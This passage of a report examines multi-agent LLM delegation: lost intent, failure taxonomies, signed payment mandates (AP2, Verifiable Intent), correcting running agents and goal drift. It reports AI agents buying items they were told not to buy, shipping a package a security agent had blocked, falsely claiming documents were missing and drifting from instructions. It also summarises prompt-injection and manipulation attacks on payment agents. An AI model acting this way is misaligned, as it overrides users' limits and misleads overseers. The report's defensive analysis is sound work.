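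The 0.95 is only an illustration, and real planners won't have one fixed rate. In the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, delegating once left accuracy unchanged for old facts and multiplied it by 0.88 for new ones. If lost intent explained that whole drop, which it probably doesn't, four restatements would preserve the intent 60% of the time.

### What studies of failure have counted

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known count of failures among agents. Its taxonomy, MAST, is based on 1,642 traces from seven systems and groups 14 kinds of failure into three categories. System design issues account for 44.2% of the failures, and the rest are misalignment between agents or poor checking of results. *ToMAS* (2026), a later benchmark built on these failures, cites the study as evidence that most failures come from specification and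 coordination rather than weak models.

Disobeying the task specification accounts for only 11.8 percentage points of the 44.2% of failures, and an agent that disobeys a specification has at least received one. Much of the rest consists of agents repeating steps or not recognising when to stop, so the figure doesn't show that better instructions could prevent 44.2% of failures. A language model also assigned the labels, and the systems date from 2025 or earlier. The categories have lasted better than the percentages, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches them to three places where a person can put a check: the task given to each agent, the handoffs, and the criteria for completion.

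Later studies have used or extended MAST, but none gives an updated share for lost intent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared MAST with three failures by groups of agents that were estimating probabilities. Two clearly matched the taxonomy, and the third did not fit any single kind of failure in it.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the 20 kinds of failure it identifies is *scope distortion*, in which a limit such as a price ceiling or an approval step is dropped, narrowed or broadened when a task is delegated. The study shows that newer models still lose limits. It doesn't show whether they do so less often than older models, because it didn't measure failure rates and its agents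 worked for different people or organisations, sometimes with opposed interests.

### How much a worker should see

The simplest remedy is to send the original request to every worker along with its task. A worker that has read the request can also notice when its task conflicts with it. If the task is "delete the old payment code", only a worker that has read the request can know that refunds on old orders still need that code.

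A worker given more text may overlook its own limits among everyone else's, as happened with the large instruction file at OpenAI. It might also start on another agent's work. Isolated workers like Cursor's stay focused, but only the planners can notice a conflict.

The experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues offers some evidence that seeing more of the work helps. When a web page refused access, single agents answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% for planners that had to delegate. A single agent sees which source failed and can try another, whereas a planner learns of the failure only if the worker mentions it. Refusals were more frequent with delegation, so the affected items may have been harder. Each request also covered only a few items, so the experiment provides little evidence about jobs too large for one agent's context, where delegation has the most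 to offer.

Agents also don't reliably look for information available to them. In the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, agents had a directory of colleagues they could ask for missing documents. Whether they asked depended mostly on whether the task named the colleague who had the document. Some reported that a document had not been provided, though they had never contacted the agent that held it. An agent could likewise fail to open a link to the brief at the end of a task. It would probably help to say when to open it, for example "before you delete anything, check the brief for features that still use it".

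### Passing on the purpose

Armies have long had to pass orders through several levels of command to people who cannot easily ask questions. Their approach, now called *mission command*, goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. An order states a task and its purpose, and leaves much of the method to the subordinate. In US Army practice, leaders also learn the intent of the commander two levels above them. If the situation changes and the task no longer serves its purpose, they can depart from the task.

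For the worker in the shop, this would add two sentences to the task: "The purpose is for renewals to continue without subscribers noticing. This is part of moving the whole shop to the new payment system." They are much shorter than the full brief and help the worker judge cases that nobody foresaw.

A worker needs to know the limits on a task as well as its purpose. If it knows only that renewals should continue, it might decide that an early start on Saturday is the best way to keep them going. Officers also share years of training, so they can infer a great deal from a short statement of intent, whereas a new worker has only what its model has learned and the text it is given. Apparently, no one has run a controlled test of the idea with agents.

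In mission command, subordinates also check their understanding of an order by explaining the intent and their own task back to the commander. A planner could ask its workers to do the same before they begin. If the worker answers, "I will convert all the records now and test the live ones carefully", anyone who knows about the ban can see the mistake. The subscriptions planner could catch it because it received a weakened form of the ban. But if the root planner had dropped the ban entirely, the subscriptions planner would approve the answer, so some of these explanations need to go to an agent that has the original brief.

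### Structured handoffs and contracts

Planners can pass on a limit without rewording it. Sun and colleagues took 64 damaged handoffs and added back four pieces of information: that the action must stop, what condition must be met first, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. They tested the damaged and repaired versions on two models. With the repaired versions, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero, and the share of runs in which the models recognised the limit rose from 6.2% to 99.2%.

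The explicit stop mattered most. Without it, the other three pieces still left forbidden actions at 7%, and the models recognised the limit in only 40.6% of runs. In a related test, restoring the condition alone hardly helped, with forbidden actions at 73.4% compared with 81.2% for no repair. In the shop, the four lines could be:

- Stop: do not change live subscriptions.
- Until: Monday, when the old company has finished billing.
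- Who can lift this: the owner.
- Meanwhile: convert a copy of the records.

Software can copy these lines into every task under the subscriptions planner, so they reach the workers unchanged. The planners can then reword everything else. Someone still has to decide which limits to copy, because sending all of them to everyone would recreate the problem of the long brief.

A structured handoff can also help information get back to the planner, if the form requires the worker to report departures and failures, as Cursor's does. The evidence for this is weaker. Stojanovska and colleagues told workers to report failed searches and banned repeating the same search, but the gains were limited. The planner also has to accept the report. In one run, a worker gave the correct publication year for a novel, but the planner concluded that the worker was wrong because the planner recalled a later date.

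Sometimes the planner has no obligation to act on a worker's report. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe a software release in which a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK" and the release agent shipped it anyway. A harness could prevent this by holding the task until someone with the authority to decide has answered the report.

A *contract* also specifies, before the work starts, how the planner will judge the result. Writing one forces the planner to be precise, because it is hard to write acceptance criteria for a task that is vague or overlaps with another. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as planners, lists vague roles such as "check this" and overlapping responsibilities among the common faults.

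But the criteria also restate the owner's specification, so they can omit parts of it. If the planner has lost the ban on weekend changes, its criteria will require only that every record convert without errors, and a worker can meet them by converting the records on a Saturday. Taking some criteria directly from the owner's specification avoids this.

### Google DeepMind's framework

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) makes contracts part of a broader framework for how agents choose tasks, bid for them, report progress, receive permissions and prove that they have finished. It argues that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as work, and that it requires clear roles and clear intent.

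Tomašev and colleagues' central rule for dividing work is *contract-first decomposition*: a planner may delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the planner divides the task further until each piece matches an available check, such as a software test or a formal proof. They also suggest adding a field to the messages between agents that states what evidence the planner will require. A worker that cannot produce the evidence must decline the task.

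Under the restatement model, each extra level of division is another restatement, so a planner that follows the rule and keeps dividing to make the pieces checkable gives the intent more chances to get lost. Some wishes also apply only to the whole task. For example, no single piece of the move has "subscribers should not notice" as its own checkable result. The framework does let people take on tasks that need human judgement, which would cover some of these wishes.

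Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the *zone of indifference* from the study of organisations, meaning the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking. They argue that current models comply with almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a slightly wrong task can pass from agent to agent without any of them questioning it. They want agents to stop and challenge ambiguous requests, but not so often that people begin approving everything automatically. Such an agent, told to "take care with live subscriptions", would ask what it must not do.

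For long chains they propose *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. Going back to the person restarts the chain, because the next restatement begins from the person's own words. Accepting liability, like much of the framework, suits a market in which agents belong to different companies and post deposits. It makes little difference when all the agents work for the shop, because the owner bears the loss anyway.

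The paper reports no experiments, although *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) calls it a comprehensive empirical study. Results from other studies are relevant to parts of it. Sun and colleagues found that a prompt to request human approval reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero, even though the handoffs were still damaged. This supports stopping to ask, at least in simple invented tasks where some trace of the problem remains in the text. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Checks happened only where the system's rules forced them, which is a good reason to build verification into the messages instead of leaving it to the agents.

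The framework also relies on planners to judge when to delegate, since the contract for a small, low-risk task can take more effort than the task itself. The planners that Stojanovska and colleagues tested judged this poorly. When free to choose, they answered 21% of the items from memory, and their average accuracy was two to three percentage points lower than when they had to delegate everything.

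## Signed records of what a person authorised

A planner can pass the owner's limits to its workers, but companies outside the system have never seen the owner's request. When an unfamiliar agent orders a $90 jacket from a shop and offers a customer's card, the shop and the card company have to decide whether the customer wanted the jacket, but most payment systems assume that a person pressed "buy".

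In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a case in which a person asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer records the order, the payment service records the charge, and the agent's provider records the instruction. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The agent may have used an access token that the person approved weeks earlier, and the retailer can only check that the token is valid.

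### Signatures and credentials

A *digital signature* shows who approved a text and whether anyone has changed it since. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign, software computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the text, and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. If someone changes "$200" to "$300", the check fails.

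A *verifiable credential* is a signed statement about someone, such as a bank's statement that a key on a certain phone belongs to one of its cardholders. The holder can reveal only the parts that the other side needs, because the issuer signs a separate hash of each part. The issuer adds random data to each part before hashing it, so that nobody can guess the hidden parts from their hashes.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

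Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, the first version had an *intent mandate* for the request, a cart mandate for the final basket and a payment mandate. Version 0.2, from April 2026, reduces these to two. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a *Checkout Mandate* authorises what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. A *Payment Mandate* authorises the payment and goes to the *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, and other companies that process the payment. Either mandate can be *open*, meaning it sets limits, or *closed*, meaning it approves one purchase. The open Checkout Mandate has largely replaced the intent mandate.

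When the person is present, a purchase has five steps:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts two closed mandates and sends them to a *trusted surface*, a screen that must run on ordinary code and not on a language model.
3. The person reads the mandates and approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
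4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches its basket, and its payment processor checks that the token is for this purchase.
5. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts.

Both closed mandates contain the hash of the merchant's signed basket, so nobody can use the approval to pay for a different one.

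When the person will be absent, they approve open mandates beforehand, which contain the limits and the agent's public key. The agent later fills a basket, writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider receive the open and closed mandates together. They check the signature on the limits, the agent's signature on the purchase, and whether the purchase is within the limits. A merchant that cannot tell whether a purchase meets a limit can return an error, which may bring the person back to decide.

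### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) is a draft standard for similar records, which the company published in March. It has up to three layers.

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The person's email address, the last four digits of the card, and the public key of the person's device | About a year |
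| 2, person present | The person's device | The final basket and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, person absent | The person's device | The limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, person absent | The agent | One record of the payment for the card network and one of the basket for the merchant | About five minutes |

When the person is present, the agent only forwards the approval, so there is no third layer. Each layer contains the public key for checking the signature on the next, so a checker can trace a purchase back to the person. Checkers enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant. A product's name, brand, colour and size are only descriptive, so a buyer who insists on size 9 needs a limit that specifies the exact product code.

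### How far companies have adopted them

More than 60 companies, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported AP2 at its launch, but their support does not show that they use it. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) could not find a complete public deployment to examine for their August security analysis, *Beyond the Mandate*, so they built their own. AP2's sample programs simulate the payment companies. Google has since handed work on the specification to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards.

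Google, IBM and the payments company Fiserv are among the companies committed to Verifiable Intent, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reported that Mastercard planned to build the standard into Agent Pay, its payment service for agents. By November, Mastercard had also partnered with OpenAI to broaden access to shopping by agents, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026). None of these announcements shows how many purchases carry a signed record of the buyer's limits.

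### Two concert tickets

Suppose a person asks an agent to "buy two concert tickets for at most 200 dollars by Friday". The agent finds two suitable sellers and drafts open AP2 mandates with these limits:

| Limit | Mandate | Value | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Checkout | Two tickets from a list of acceptable ticket codes | Seller |
| Merchants | Checkout | Seller A or Seller B | Seller |
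| Price | Payment | At most 20,000 cents, in US dollars | Credential provider and card network |
| Payees | Payment | Seller A or Seller B | Credential provider and card network |
| Payment date | Payment | No later than Friday | Credential provider and card network |
| Expiry | Both | The end of Friday | Whoever receives the mandate |

A spending limit can be misread if its unit is unclear. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the price limit in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like an amount in dollars. The documentation states no unit for a separate limit on total spending and gives 1000.00 as the example. If an agent writes a total limit of 20,000 in cents and the checker reads it in dollars, the limit will be a hundred times too high.

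With the limits written correctly, the checks catch most simple violations.

| What the agent tries | What catches it |
|---|---|
| It changes $200 to $300 in the signed limits | Signature check, because the text no longer matches |
| It uses mandates that it copied from another agent | Signature check, because it doesn't have that agent's private key |
| It uses the approval for one basket to pay for another | Comparison of the basket hashes |
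| It spends $230, orders three tickets or uses Seller C | Limit check, although every signature is valid |
| It pays on Saturday | Date and expiry checks |
| It buys two seats at opposite ends of the hall | Nothing, if both ticket codes are on the list |
| It buys a pair after another agent has already bought one | Nothing, if each agent has its own mandates |

### Several agents and one budget

The last violation can happen even if every agent is honest. Suppose the person gives five agents separate mandates with the same limits, and each agent independently has a 60% chance of finding a pair of tickets for $190. The chance that at least one agent succeeds is 99%, but there is also a 91% chance that two or more buy tickets. On average the agents spend $570 in total, and at worst the person ends up with ten tickets for $950, even though each agent stayed within its $200 limit.

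Dividing the money doesn't work here, because an agent with $40 cannot buy a pair. The agents could instead share a budget. If they have already spent s, a checker approves a new payment a only if

s + a ≤ B

where B is the whole budget, and then adds a to s. The check and the addition have to happen as one step. Otherwise two checkers could both see that the agents have spent nothing and both approve $190.

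AP2's budget limit follows this rule, but it counts only the purchases made under one mandate. Each open mandate contains a single agent's key, so five agents with their own mandates have five budgets. To share one budget, they would have to buy through a single agent or service that holds the key. A budget also limits only the amount spent, so at $95 a pair, the agents could buy four tickets and still be under $200.

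A single-use authorisation suits the tickets better. All five agents search, but only one has mandates and can buy. AP2 forbids that agent from presenting its open mandates again until it receives a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But if Seller A is slow to answer, Seller B's tickets may sell out. The agent also cannot buy one ticket from each seller, because AP2 does not yet let one open Checkout Mandate cover several purchases.

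The single-use rule relies heavily on the software around the buying agent. AP2 allows credential providers and card networks to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't require them to. Aviv and colleagues make this check a security requirement for the companies that verify mandates, which is safer because a hijacked agent might break its own rule. Shared budgets may be further from working in practice. Farigate's *What your agent platform must present*, documentation for a product that verifies AP2 mandates, says the software records limits on budgets and repeat purchases but doesn't yet enforce them across purchases.

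### Narrowing authority at each delegation

If a coordinating agent passes its authority to other agents, it should be able to add limits but not remove any. Let A₁ be the set of purchases that the person allows, A₂ the set that the coordinator allows, and so on down the chain. The last agent may make only the purchases in every set:

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

For example, the coordinator might restrict one agent to Seller A and $180. If it mistakenly set the limit at $250, a purchase for $230 would still fail, because the person's $200 limit also applies. AP2's rules require the checker to test the purchase against every limit in the chain of mandates and to treat any limit it doesn't recognise as a failure. These limits reach the checker unchanged, even if a planner loses some of the task's meaning when rewording it.

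Narrowing each agent's authority doesn't keep the group within the limit a person set. If a person authorises a coordinator to spend $200 and it gives five agents limits of $180 each, every agent has less authority than the coordinator, but together they can spend $900. The coordinator must also keep the sum of their limits within $200 or have them share a $200 budget.

The current specifications do not cover this kind of delegation. AP2 leaves the transfer of mandates between shopping agents out of scope, and Verifiable Intent's chain runs from the credential provider to the person to one agent. *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that passing a request through several agents creates more opportunities to tamper with it, gain extra permissions or bypass its limits.

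### Tying an agent to a person

An open mandate contains the key of the agent that may use it. AP2 has two ways to show that a real person approved the mandate. With a *user credential*, a bank or another issuer vouches for the system that obtained the person's consent. The person can use one credential with many agents, and a shop only has to trust the issuer. With a *trusted agent provider*, the company behind the agent shows the person the mandate and signs it after they approve. This is simpler, but each shop has to decide which agent companies to trust, and those companies vouch for their own products. They must also keep their signing keys where the agents cannot use them on their own.

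A shop may also want to know whose software is contacting it. According to its page on agent commerce, Mastercard has worked with the internet company Cloudflare to support Web Bot Auth, which uses signatures to verify an agent's identity. Such a signature doesn't show that anyone wanted the purchase. The signing key also identifies only whoever controls it, so a shop could not tell apart 500 workers that shared one.

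AP2 treats every agent, even a known one, as a potential attacker and relies on the limits to contain the damage. This design assumes that nobody can reliably prevent *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads malicious text and follows it as an instruction.

### Approval is not understanding

A signature proves that someone approved a statement, but not that they understood it or that it captures what they want. In AP2, the shopping agent writes the statement. Suppose the agent reads "at most 200 dollars" as the price of each ticket and drafts a limit of 40,000 cents. The person glances at the screen and approves it. The agent then spends $390, which is within every limit, and all the signatures are valid.

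AP2's documentation cites the principle "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" in response to the problem of agents that misread a request or make things up. But the model still infers what the person wants when it drafts the mandate, and the person's signature then authorises that inference. Mandates help verify that a purchase is within the limits, but checking that the limits match what the person wants still depends on that person reading the screen.

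An attacker can exploit this without forging anything, by manipulating the product listings, tool results or messages that an agent reads so that it produces a valid mandate for the wrong purchase. Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to version 0.2, eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. The designers reply that limits cap the loss even when the agent chooses badly. This helps, although the person may still pay $200 for tickets they don't want.

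The designers' main safeguard is the consent screen. Before the person leaves, the agent must state what it thinks it should buy, and the person must approve this on the trusted surface. Because ordinary code runs the screen, the agent cannot show one price and have the person sign another. The screen does not help someone who approves without reading, and AP2's documentation reports no tests of how often people notice a wrong limit. People would probably notice one more often in a plain sentence, such as "The agent may spend up to $400 on two tickets", than in a list of fields. One approval with a shared budget would also be easier to check than hundreds of separate mandates.

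Circumstances can change after the person signs. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, Verifiable Intent's limits do not cover circumstances at the time the agent acts. If the concert moves to another city on Wednesday, the agent can still buy the tickets on Thursday.

### Disputes and privacy

If a buyer disputes a charge, the card network can compare the complaint with the signed mandates and receipts, which show what the person approved and what each company saw. AP2 does not specify how the network should use this evidence or how long companies must keep it, and Verifiable Intent does not cover disputes. In the $390 case, the signed limit of $400 would probably count against the buyer, even though the agent made the mistake.

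Luitel's article in Fortune proposes that the agent's provider also preserve the original request. The network could then compare "at most 200 dollars" with the limit the agent drafted. A US Senate bill from July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways to verify that a person delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the different companies' records.

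Preserving the request puts privacy at risk, because people may tell an agent much more than a shop needs to know. AP2 is designed to keep these conversations private and splits the purchase records so that the merchant gets the basket details and the credential provider gets the payment details. Both mandates contain the basket hash so that someone can link them in a dispute, but companies that agreed to share data could also link them for other reasons.

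The price limit is sensitive too. The merchant's payment processor may see that the buyer would pay up to $200, and AP2 allows one company to be both merchant and processor. Such a company could reject a $150 order and offer the same tickets again for $195.

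## Changing course while the agents are working

A brief or a signed mandate records what a person wanted at one moment. Halfway through the shop's move, the owner decides to keep gift cards on the old system. By then, 500 workers may be acting on the earlier instruction. How steerable they are depends on three quantities:

- *Reach* is the share of the affected agents that receive the correction.
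- *Delay* is the time between sending the correction and the agents acting on it.
- *Fidelity* is the share of the agents receiving it whose later work follows it.

Suppose the correction affects all 500 workers, 450 receive it, and 80% of those follow it. Then 360 workers change course and 140 don't. If the workers together finish 1,000 tasks an hour and the correction takes 20 minutes to arrive, they complete about 333 tasks under the old instruction in the meantime. At $2 a task, redoing those costs about $670.

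A success rate for the finished work combines all three quantities into one number. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites tests in which agents scored well overall but adapted slowly or recovered poorly after the goal changed.

### How well one agent takes a correction

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, measured delay and fidelity together. They rewrote 165 web tasks, such as shopping online or comparing routes on a map, so that the first request was incomplete, wrong or too specific. When the agent was about 60% of the way through the task, they sent a message with the correction. They then measured SR(k), the share of runs that achieve the corrected goal within k actions of that message.

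When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 50% of runs within 10 actions and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 40% and 44%, and three open-weight models ended between 23% and 30%. Success hardly rose after the tenth action, but these runs averaged only 10 to 15 actions, so most may have ended by then. The comparison runs never received the correction, so the results don't show how many tasks the agents could have solved with the right request from the start. The results also cover only models from 2025.

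An agent's acknowledgement of a new instruction is weak evidence that the agent will follow it. In one of the failures, the user changed the starting point while an agent was comparing walking and driving times. An agent can acknowledge such a change, leave the old address in the form, and report the times for the wrong route. So 500 replies of "understood" give the shop owner little evidence that the agents are following the new instruction.

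An agent can also apply a correction only to new work. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models take over a simulated investment fund after its goal had switched from low emissions to profit. Most models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks the fund already held, even though the instructions covered the whole budget. In the shop, workers might leave gift cards out of new code but not restore the gift-card code they have already converted. The correction needs to cover finished work explicitly.

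### Ways to send a correction

A person can reach a running population through several channels, and they fail in different ways.

| Channel | Which agents it reaches | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the shared specification | Those that read it again | At each agent's next look | An agent in the middle of a task may never look |
| Messaging the planners | Workers that get new tasks | After the planners reword it | The wording may lose its force |
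| Changing what a tool returns | Those that use the tool | At each agent's next call | Agents can work around the tool |
| Reassigning tasks | The chosen workers' replacements | After a restart | Half-finished work may go to waste |
| Pausing or stopping | Every agent the harness controls | Once current actions end | It gives no new direction |

In notes that Wroblewski published, Clement Pang advises keeping the specification outside the agents' context windows, where they can search and edit it as they work. Corrections can then be kept permanently in one place. But an agent that has spent a long time on the old goal may not respond to an unannounced edit. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their standing instructions to favour low emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B consistently kept to the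 old goal, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless it reasoned before acting. It is safer to edit the specification and also tell the agents that it has changed.

The harness can deliver that message. David Cramer's agent at Sentry subscribes to events such as failed tests and review comments, and the harness inserts them into the agent's conversation as messages from the user. The same mechanism could wake a sleeping worker when the specification changes.

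Cramer also recommends using tools to steer the agent. If it tries to submit code the wrong way, a firewall blocks the attempt and returns instructions for the right way. The shop could have the conversion tool refuse gift cards and return the new rule. Agents may give text from a tool less weight than an instruction, but the refusal works even if the agent ignores the explanation.

Reassigning a task gives it to a worker with no history of pursuing the old goal. This advantage disappears if the replacement receives the old worker's full transcript, because models often continue patterns in their context. Starting the replacement with the new brief and the current files is safer.

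Pausing has the widest reach and depends least on the model, but the harness has to choose a safe moment. If it halts a worker between charging a customer and recording the order, the next worker might charge the customer again. For the gift cards, the owner could pause the affected workers, edit the specification, message the planners, and resume them once the conversion tool refuses gift cards.

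### When agents leave the goal by themselves

Agents may need steering even when the owner's wishes stay the same, because their goals can drift. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe goal drift as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal through actions that each look reasonable. In one of their examples, an agent's first search identifies the actress it needs to answer a question, but the agent then runs three more searches on the same film. In a group of agents, a verifier meant to admit only certain answers keeps rejecting good ones, and the task fails even though the other agents had solved it.

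*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two kinds of drift that a single score would combine. In *commitment drift*, the goal is missing from the agent's later context. In *binding drift*, the goal and the things it refers to are both present, but the agent loses the connection between them. A worker in the shop might no longer have the ban on changing live subscriptions in its context, or it might still have the ban but lose track of which records are live. Repeating the ban would help in the first case, but a list of the live records would probably help more in the second.

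Recent models resist drift well in some tests. Menon and colleagues told agents to maximise a fund's profit while stakeholders sent messages urging them to protect the environment. Their measure is

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

If a fund invests its whole budget, its goal drift is the share of that budget in the wrong stocks. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but goal drift in the seven newer models stayed near zero for all 30 steps.

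When the newer models took over GPT-4o-mini's record after those 30 steps, several continued its mistakes. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. This matters to anyone who saves money by giving routine work to a weak model and the difficult parts to a strong one. But in a simulated emergency room, where agents only had to sort a queue of patients, nearly all the models recovered after the same kind of takeover.

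Pressure can also come from values that a model learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents broke their instructions more over time when their surroundings pushed them towards a safety-related value such as security or privacy. A worker told to leave an old payment page alone until Monday might change it early if it repeatedly finds code comments describing the page as insecure.

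Another kind of drift occurs in larger groups. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that adapt to each other until their shared reading of a task no longer matches what the person meant, even though each one reasons correctly from the information it has. For example, workers that copy each other's notes might treat a subscription as "moved" once its record has the right format, whether or not a renewal works.

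In *Drift No More*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) looked for drift inside the model. They recorded 200 conversations among ten copies of the small model Qwen3-8B and, with help from GPT-5.5, labeled 14,832 turns as coherent or drifted. For each turn, they compared the model's internal activity with the patterns that represent its task, its role and the current state of the work. Similarity was about 0.80 in coherent turns and 0.43 in drifted ones, and it fell for all three patterns together.

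Better prompts and retrieved notes restored at most 0.03 of this similarity, while directly adjusting the model's internal activity restored 0.31. This comparison favours the adjustment because the adjustment works by raising the similarity itself. On memory tests, the adjustment beat the strongest general memory system by at most 5.7 points. It requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model cannot use it.

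None of these measures is a standard. The military review found no agreed criterion for goal drift, and no settled way to distinguish it from sensible adaptation. If a worker in the shop stops converting records and investigates a failed payment instead, an observer can't tell whether it has drifted without knowing the owner's priorities.

### An agent that steers other agents

Cursor's measures against drift relied on the agents' own notes and prompts. Shen and colleagues add a separate *steering agent* that watches the work and intervenes. It has a fast path for deciding whether to step in and a slow path for deciding what to write.

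On the fast path, the model reads the goal and the history so far and answers one question: would intervening now have a strong influence on the outcome? The model doesn't write out an answer. The software reads the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" and calculates a priority:

v = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A threshold τ then sets the chance p of starting the slow path:

p / (1 − p) = [v / (1 − v)] / [τ / (1 − τ)]

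If v is 0.8 and τ is 0.5, the chance is 80%. Raising τ to 0.9 lowers it to 31%, so an operator can change how often the steering agent intervenes without retraining it. On the slow path, the model reasons at length and writes a note of one to three sentences. The working agent sees this note only for its next action.

Training starts from moments in earlier runs. At each chosen moment, the steering agent writes four notes. The working agent continues twice from each note and twice without one, and the software averages the scores. Suppose the average is 0.3 without a note and 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with the four notes. The priority of that moment is the average size of the change:

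q = (0.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.2

The fast path learns to rank moments with a high q above those with a low q. Harm counts as much as benefit, so a moment when every note makes things worse also ranks high. The slow path learns from the direction of the change. The average of all five scores is 0.38, so training encourages the notes that led to 0.7 and 0.5 and discourages the other two. Training never changes the working agent.

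Shen and colleagues tested this on 6,125 questions that an agent answers by searching Wikipedia. The working agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B and the steering agent on the stronger Qwen3-8B. Without help, the working agent scored 42.7 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers. An untrained steering agent added 1.8 points and a trained one 6.7, with slightly under one note per question. After the same training, an agent that wrote a plan in advance added about 3.2 points to the unaided score, and one that checked the answer at the end added about 2.2. The trained steering agent also raised the scores of three working models that were not used in its training, by 5.9 to 15.8 points.

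At the highest rate of intervention, the gain rose to 17.1 points. Part of that gain could come from adding a better model rather than from correcting drift. The stronger model, Qwen3-8B, is instructed to name the exact search to run, so it may be doing much of the task itself. Shen and colleagues report no test in which it answers the questions alone.

They also built a team with a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summariser. Here the steering agent sees only the handoffs, and can let each one through, attach a note or send it back. The averages for multi-step and simple questions in this table come from their results on seven question sets.

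| Five-agent team | All questions | Multi-step questions | Simple questions | Agent turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42.5 | 35.8 | 51.5 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, at a quarter of turns | 41.4 | 37.0 | 47.3 | 13.5 |
| Untrained, at every handoff | 35.3 | 35.0 | 35.8 | 24.1 |
| Trained, at a quarter of turns | 46.4 | 43.9 | 49.7 | 10.4 |
| Trained, at every handoff | 47.8 | 46.3 | 49.8 | 11.9 |

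The whole gain comes from multi-step questions. On simple ones, even the trained steering agent lowered the score slightly. The untrained one did serious damage when it reviewed every handoff, probably because it sent back good answers, the fault Shen and colleagues describe in verifiers. Adding a supervisor to a population by writing a prompt for it could therefore make the results worse.

The fast path takes about 0.3 seconds and the slow path about 30. One graphics processor can handle 12 requests at a time. If 500 workers each took one action a minute and 15% of the actions needed a note, as in the single-agent test, three or four processors would be enough. Supervising stronger agents with longer histories would take more computing power.

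All the tests used small models and search questions with known answers. Training needs those answers to score each note, and the shop doesn't have them. The steering agent also takes its goal from the written task, so if that specification were wrong, it would guide workers back to the wrong goal. If someone changes their mind about the goal, the agent will keep steering toward the old one until the task is rewritten.

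### One command for identical agents

In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, a system is *controllable* if some series of commands can take it from any state to any other. A system of two identical agents that receive the same commands is not controllable in this sense.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the agents' positions on a line and u the command they both receive at time t:

x₁(t + 1) = a x₁(t) + b u(t)

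x₂(t + 1) = a x₂(t) + b u(t)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the command:

x₁(t + 1) − x₂(t + 1) = a [x₁(t) − x₂(t)]

No command u affects the gap between the agents. If a and b are both 1 and the agents start at 0 and 2, a command of 8 moves them to 8 and 10. If they start at the same place, they stay together.

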